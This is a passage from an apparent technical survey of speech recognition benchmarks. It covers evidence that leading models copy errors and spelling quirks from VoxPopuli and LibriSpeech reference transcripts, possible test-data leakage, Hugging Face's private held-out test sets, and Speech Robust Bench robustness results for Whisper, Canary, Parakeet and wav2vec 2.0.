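The first six models have error rates of 5.4% to 5.8% on VoxPopuli, and the other five have 6.5% or more. On average, the first six reproduced 22% of the marked errors in VoxPopuli, and the other five reproduced 5%. On the new parliamentary recordings, the averages were 14.5% and 11%, so most of the difference between the groups is specific to VoxPopuli. Phi-4 is an exception, since it reproduced errors equally often on both sets of recordings.

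Copying errors in the reference transcripts lowers a model's measured WER. If 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words are wrong, reproducing 30% of those errors instead of 2% lowers WER by about 0.8 points. The same calculation for the two groups' averages gives about 0.5 points, while the gap in WER between the groups is at least 0.7 points. Copying could therefore account for much of the leaders' advantage on VoxPopuli. But VoxPopuli is one of the leaderboard's eight test sets, so 0.8 points there changes the overall average by only 0.1. That is small next to Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper, unless similar habits also lower WER on the other sets.

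### Words the models heard and left out

Many speeches in VoxPopuli begin with "thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcripts leave out the phrase. Five of the six leading models always left it out too, and the sixth included it in 6% of clips. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the recordings down to the opening words, the same six models transcribed the phrase in 67% to 100% of cases, so they could recognize the words but omitted them when given more of the recording.

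The sound of the recording seems to trigger the copying. Most of the leading models kept copying when synthetic voices cloned from VoxPopuli speakers read the same sentences, but copied less when a generic synthetic voice read them. The added conversation had a similar effect on every leading model except Granite.

In another test, the researchers silenced a number in each recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. A recognizer with good knowledge of English can sometimes guess a number from the sentence. To separate such guesses from help that the model got from the rest of the recording, the researchers calculated

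λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / |r|

where r is the missing number, x the recording with only that number silenced, x₀ the same recording with all its sound removed, and |r| the number of characters in r. In both terms, the model has the surrounding words of the transcript. For Cohere's model, λ averaged 1.52 on real VoxPopuli recordings and 0.54 when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. For a four-character number such as a year, a λ of 1.52 means that the surrounding sound makes the right answer about 440 times as probable, compared with about 9 times for 0.54.

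A high λ alone isn't suspicious, because the rest of the audio also carries the sentence's meaning. Whisper's λ was 0.70 on the real recordings and 1.01 on the generic voice. Cohere's model did better only when the voice was from the benchmark. Some top models also recovered up to about 40% of the silenced numbers on LibriSpeech, but fewer on new recordings by LibriVox readers who started after the models were trained.

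Many models also matched their spelling to the benchmark. VoxPopuli's transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister", and six of the 11 models switched between the two to match the corpus more often than chance would explain. Standard text cleaning can hide this by converting both to one form. Within LibriSpeech, where some transcripts have "anyone" and others "any one", eight models produced the matching form more than half the time.

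To reduce the copying, the researchers estimated how adding VoxPopuli audio changed the activity of one encoder layer and removed that component from the network's calculations. This cut copying by 82% to 92% in the Cohere, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet models. Their errors against the original transcripts rose, but their errors against the corrected transcripts fell by 25% to 40% in relative terms. On these clips, the copying had improved the models' scores while making their transcripts less accurate.

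### Whether test data leaked

The most obvious explanation, that the test recordings or their transcripts were in the training data, is unproven. Lebryk and colleagues say the cause could also be memorization or repeatedly choosing models by their benchmark scores, and they ask developers to publish more about their training data.

Even without a leak, training on VoxPopuli's own training set could teach a model to omit the opening thanks, because those transcripts come from the same source as the test transcripts. Such ordinary in-domain training can't easily explain how a model recovers silenced numbers. The weaker copying on 2026 recordings doesn't distinguish in-domain training from a leak, since the Parliament's microphones and speakers have changed, and a model that had learned the patterns of the older recordings might not apply them to newer ones.

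VoxPopuli has one known leak. In the version on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. But the leading models copied 22% of the errors in those speakers' clips and 26% of the errors in other speakers' clips, so the speaker overlap doesn't explain the copying.

Test transcripts can also leak through the training text of the large language models that several recent recognizers use as decoders. Lebryk and colleagues cite earlier work that found benchmark transcripts in such training text, with a relatively small effect on WER. Copying also occurred in Parakeet, which has no such decoder.

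The two groups differ in how much audio they were trained on. Most of the models that frequently copied were trained on less than a million hours, while Qwen3-ASR had 40 million hours of weakly supervised audio and Whisper large-v3 had 5 million. A public corpus makes up a larger share of a smaller training set, so its patterns may influence the model more. But the models also differ in developer and much else, so the comparison can't show that more hours would prevent copying.

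The results suggest that Whisper large-v3 did not memorize VoxPopuli's transcripts. Its web training data is secret, and critics have reasonably suspected that it contains test recordings. A model that had memorized the transcripts should reproduce their errors, but Whisper reproduced about 2% of them, the lowest rate of all 11 models. On the subset corrected by people, it reproduced 8% of the errors, compared with 52% for Cohere's model. This evidence covers one corpus, so it doesn't rule out overlap with podcasts, talks or other test sets.

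### Private and newly recorded tests

A test set that developers have never had access to avoids most of these problems. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 such sets that the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI supplied in May 2026. They contain about 30 hours of speech, of which about 10 hours are read from scripts and the rest is conversation. The accents are American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian.

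Hugging Face runs the models on the private recordings itself. It publishes averages for scripted and conversational speech and for American and other accents, but no score for any single set, so that developers can't optimize for one. Users can add the private sets to the main average and see how each model's rank changes.

Private recordings can still be in-domain for some models. Appen and DataoceanAI, which supplied the recordings, also sell training data to companies that build recognizers. Hugging Face asked them not to give these recordings to clients, but a client may have bought similar ones. Hugging Face limits this possible advantage by using two suppliers and weighting them equally. It also leaves the private sets out of the default ranking, partly because of the possible advantage, so that ranking depends entirely on public test sets.

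Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) built *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, a broader held-out test of voice systems that also comes from Hume AI. Its speech recognition part covers emotional speech, English accents, background music and noise, and conversations in which people talk over each other. They report that these conditions reveal failures that the usual clean-speech benchmarks miss.

A recognizer with a low average error on public test sets can make far more errors in a real application. On Godambe and colleagues' private recordings of Indian-accented customer-support calls, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 28.7%, nearly four times its leaderboard average. Telephone audio and accent both make these calls difficult, and the text cleaning may have differed from the leaderboard's.

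### Speech Robust Bench

Private recordings can show that a recognizer fails, but the cause is often unclear, because accent, vocabulary, microphone and noise all change at once. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) mostly changes one thing at a time. It has 114 kinds of corruption and other difficult conditions, making it a much larger version of OpenAI's test of Whisper in pub noise.

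Most of the conditions are altered versions of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM and a Spanish audiobook corpus. The alterations include noise at four levels, echo, filtering, changes of speed and pitch, and effects such as chorus and tremolo. Synthetic voices also read the same texts. Real recordings cover accents (from Common Voice) and social gatherings (from CHiME-6 and AMI, with near and distant microphones). The benchmark also includes adversarial attacks, which are sounds generated to make a recognizer fail.

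The researchers measure robustness by how much the error rises:

WERD = WER(difficult condition) − WER(clean speech)

The real recordings are compared with clean speech from LibriSpeech, or from Spanish audiobooks for Spanish. Before averaging, each rise in error is divided by an estimate of how much the condition degrades sound quality, taken from programs that predict human ratings of audio. A recognizer is therefore penalized more for errors on recordings that still sound good. WERD resembles the simple drop in accuracy that Taori and colleagues replaced with effective robustness, and it favours models that already do badly on clean speech.

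The table gives some of the English results without adversarial attacks. Lower is better in every column. The last three columns are normalized increases in error. The first of these is the average of the three published category scores for real recordings, and the second is the average of the six for simulated conditions.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | WER, clean speech | Real accents and gatherings | Simulated conditions | All nine categories |
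|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V2 | 1,550 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 5.1 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 1,100 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 7.9 | 29.9 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC | 1,100 | 6.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Canary 1B | 1,000 | 6.0 | 32.1 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 | 7.7 | 59.4 | 20.5 | 33.5 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 9.6 | 47.3 | 26.7 | 33.6 |

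Nvidia's Canary was then first on the Open ASR Leaderboard and Whisper Large V2 was tenth, but on this benchmark Whisper was first and Canary fifth. More than half of the difference comes from special effects and room acoustics, and less than a quarter from accents and social gatherings, so Canary's disadvantage was mainly in handling changes to the signal. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's web data included music, film soundtracks and recordings from many kinds of room. They didn't test this, and OpenAI has not released the data.

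Larger models tended to be more robust. In the Whisper family, whose models all trained on the same collection, the score improved from 33.6 for the base model to 13.0 for the largest. The Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families showed the same pattern, but HuBERT, which like wav2vec 2.0 was pre-trained on untranscribed speech, did not.

Shah and colleagues also plotted the rise in error against hours of training data and found only a minor effect. They conclude that small models are less robust even when trained on large datasets, which they say runs somewhat counter to the prevailing view. But an hour of audiobooks counts the same as an hour of web audio in the plot, so it can't show whether the diversity of the data matters.

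Whisper base and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model have almost the same overall score in the table, although Whisper base has less than a quarter of the parameters. Whisper base did better in seven of the nine categories, including accents and both kinds of social gathering. Its average is poor mainly because of ordinary audio processing, such as filtering and changes in volume, where it scored 88.8 against 30.7 for wav2vec 2.0. These results suggest that Whisper's web audio was better preparation for meetings and accents than wav2vec 2.0's 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The designs differ too, so the training data may not be the only reason.

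Robustness to corrupted audio and robustness to a new domain are thus partly separate. Phone calls and dinner parties differ from audiobooks in speaker, vocabulary and style of speech, which added echo leaves unchanged. Every model in the table lost far more accuracy on the real recordings than on the simulated conditions, although the dinner parties and meetings also have noise and distant microphones.

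The models ranked differently again under adversarial attacks. With attacks designed separately for each recording, error rose by 31 points for the LibriSpeech-only wav2vec 2.0 model, 54 for Whisper Large V2 and about 70 for the two Parakeet models. Yet the wav2vec 2.0 models were among the least robust to ordinary noise and accents.

Canary's Spanish results show that a model can do well on audiobooks but poorly on accented speech. It had the lowest error on clean Spanish, 3.2% against 5.8% for Whisper Large V2. On accented Spanish from Common Voice, Canary's error rose by 205 points, so it must have added many words that nobody said. After normalization, the rise was 700 for Canary and 7 for Whisper.
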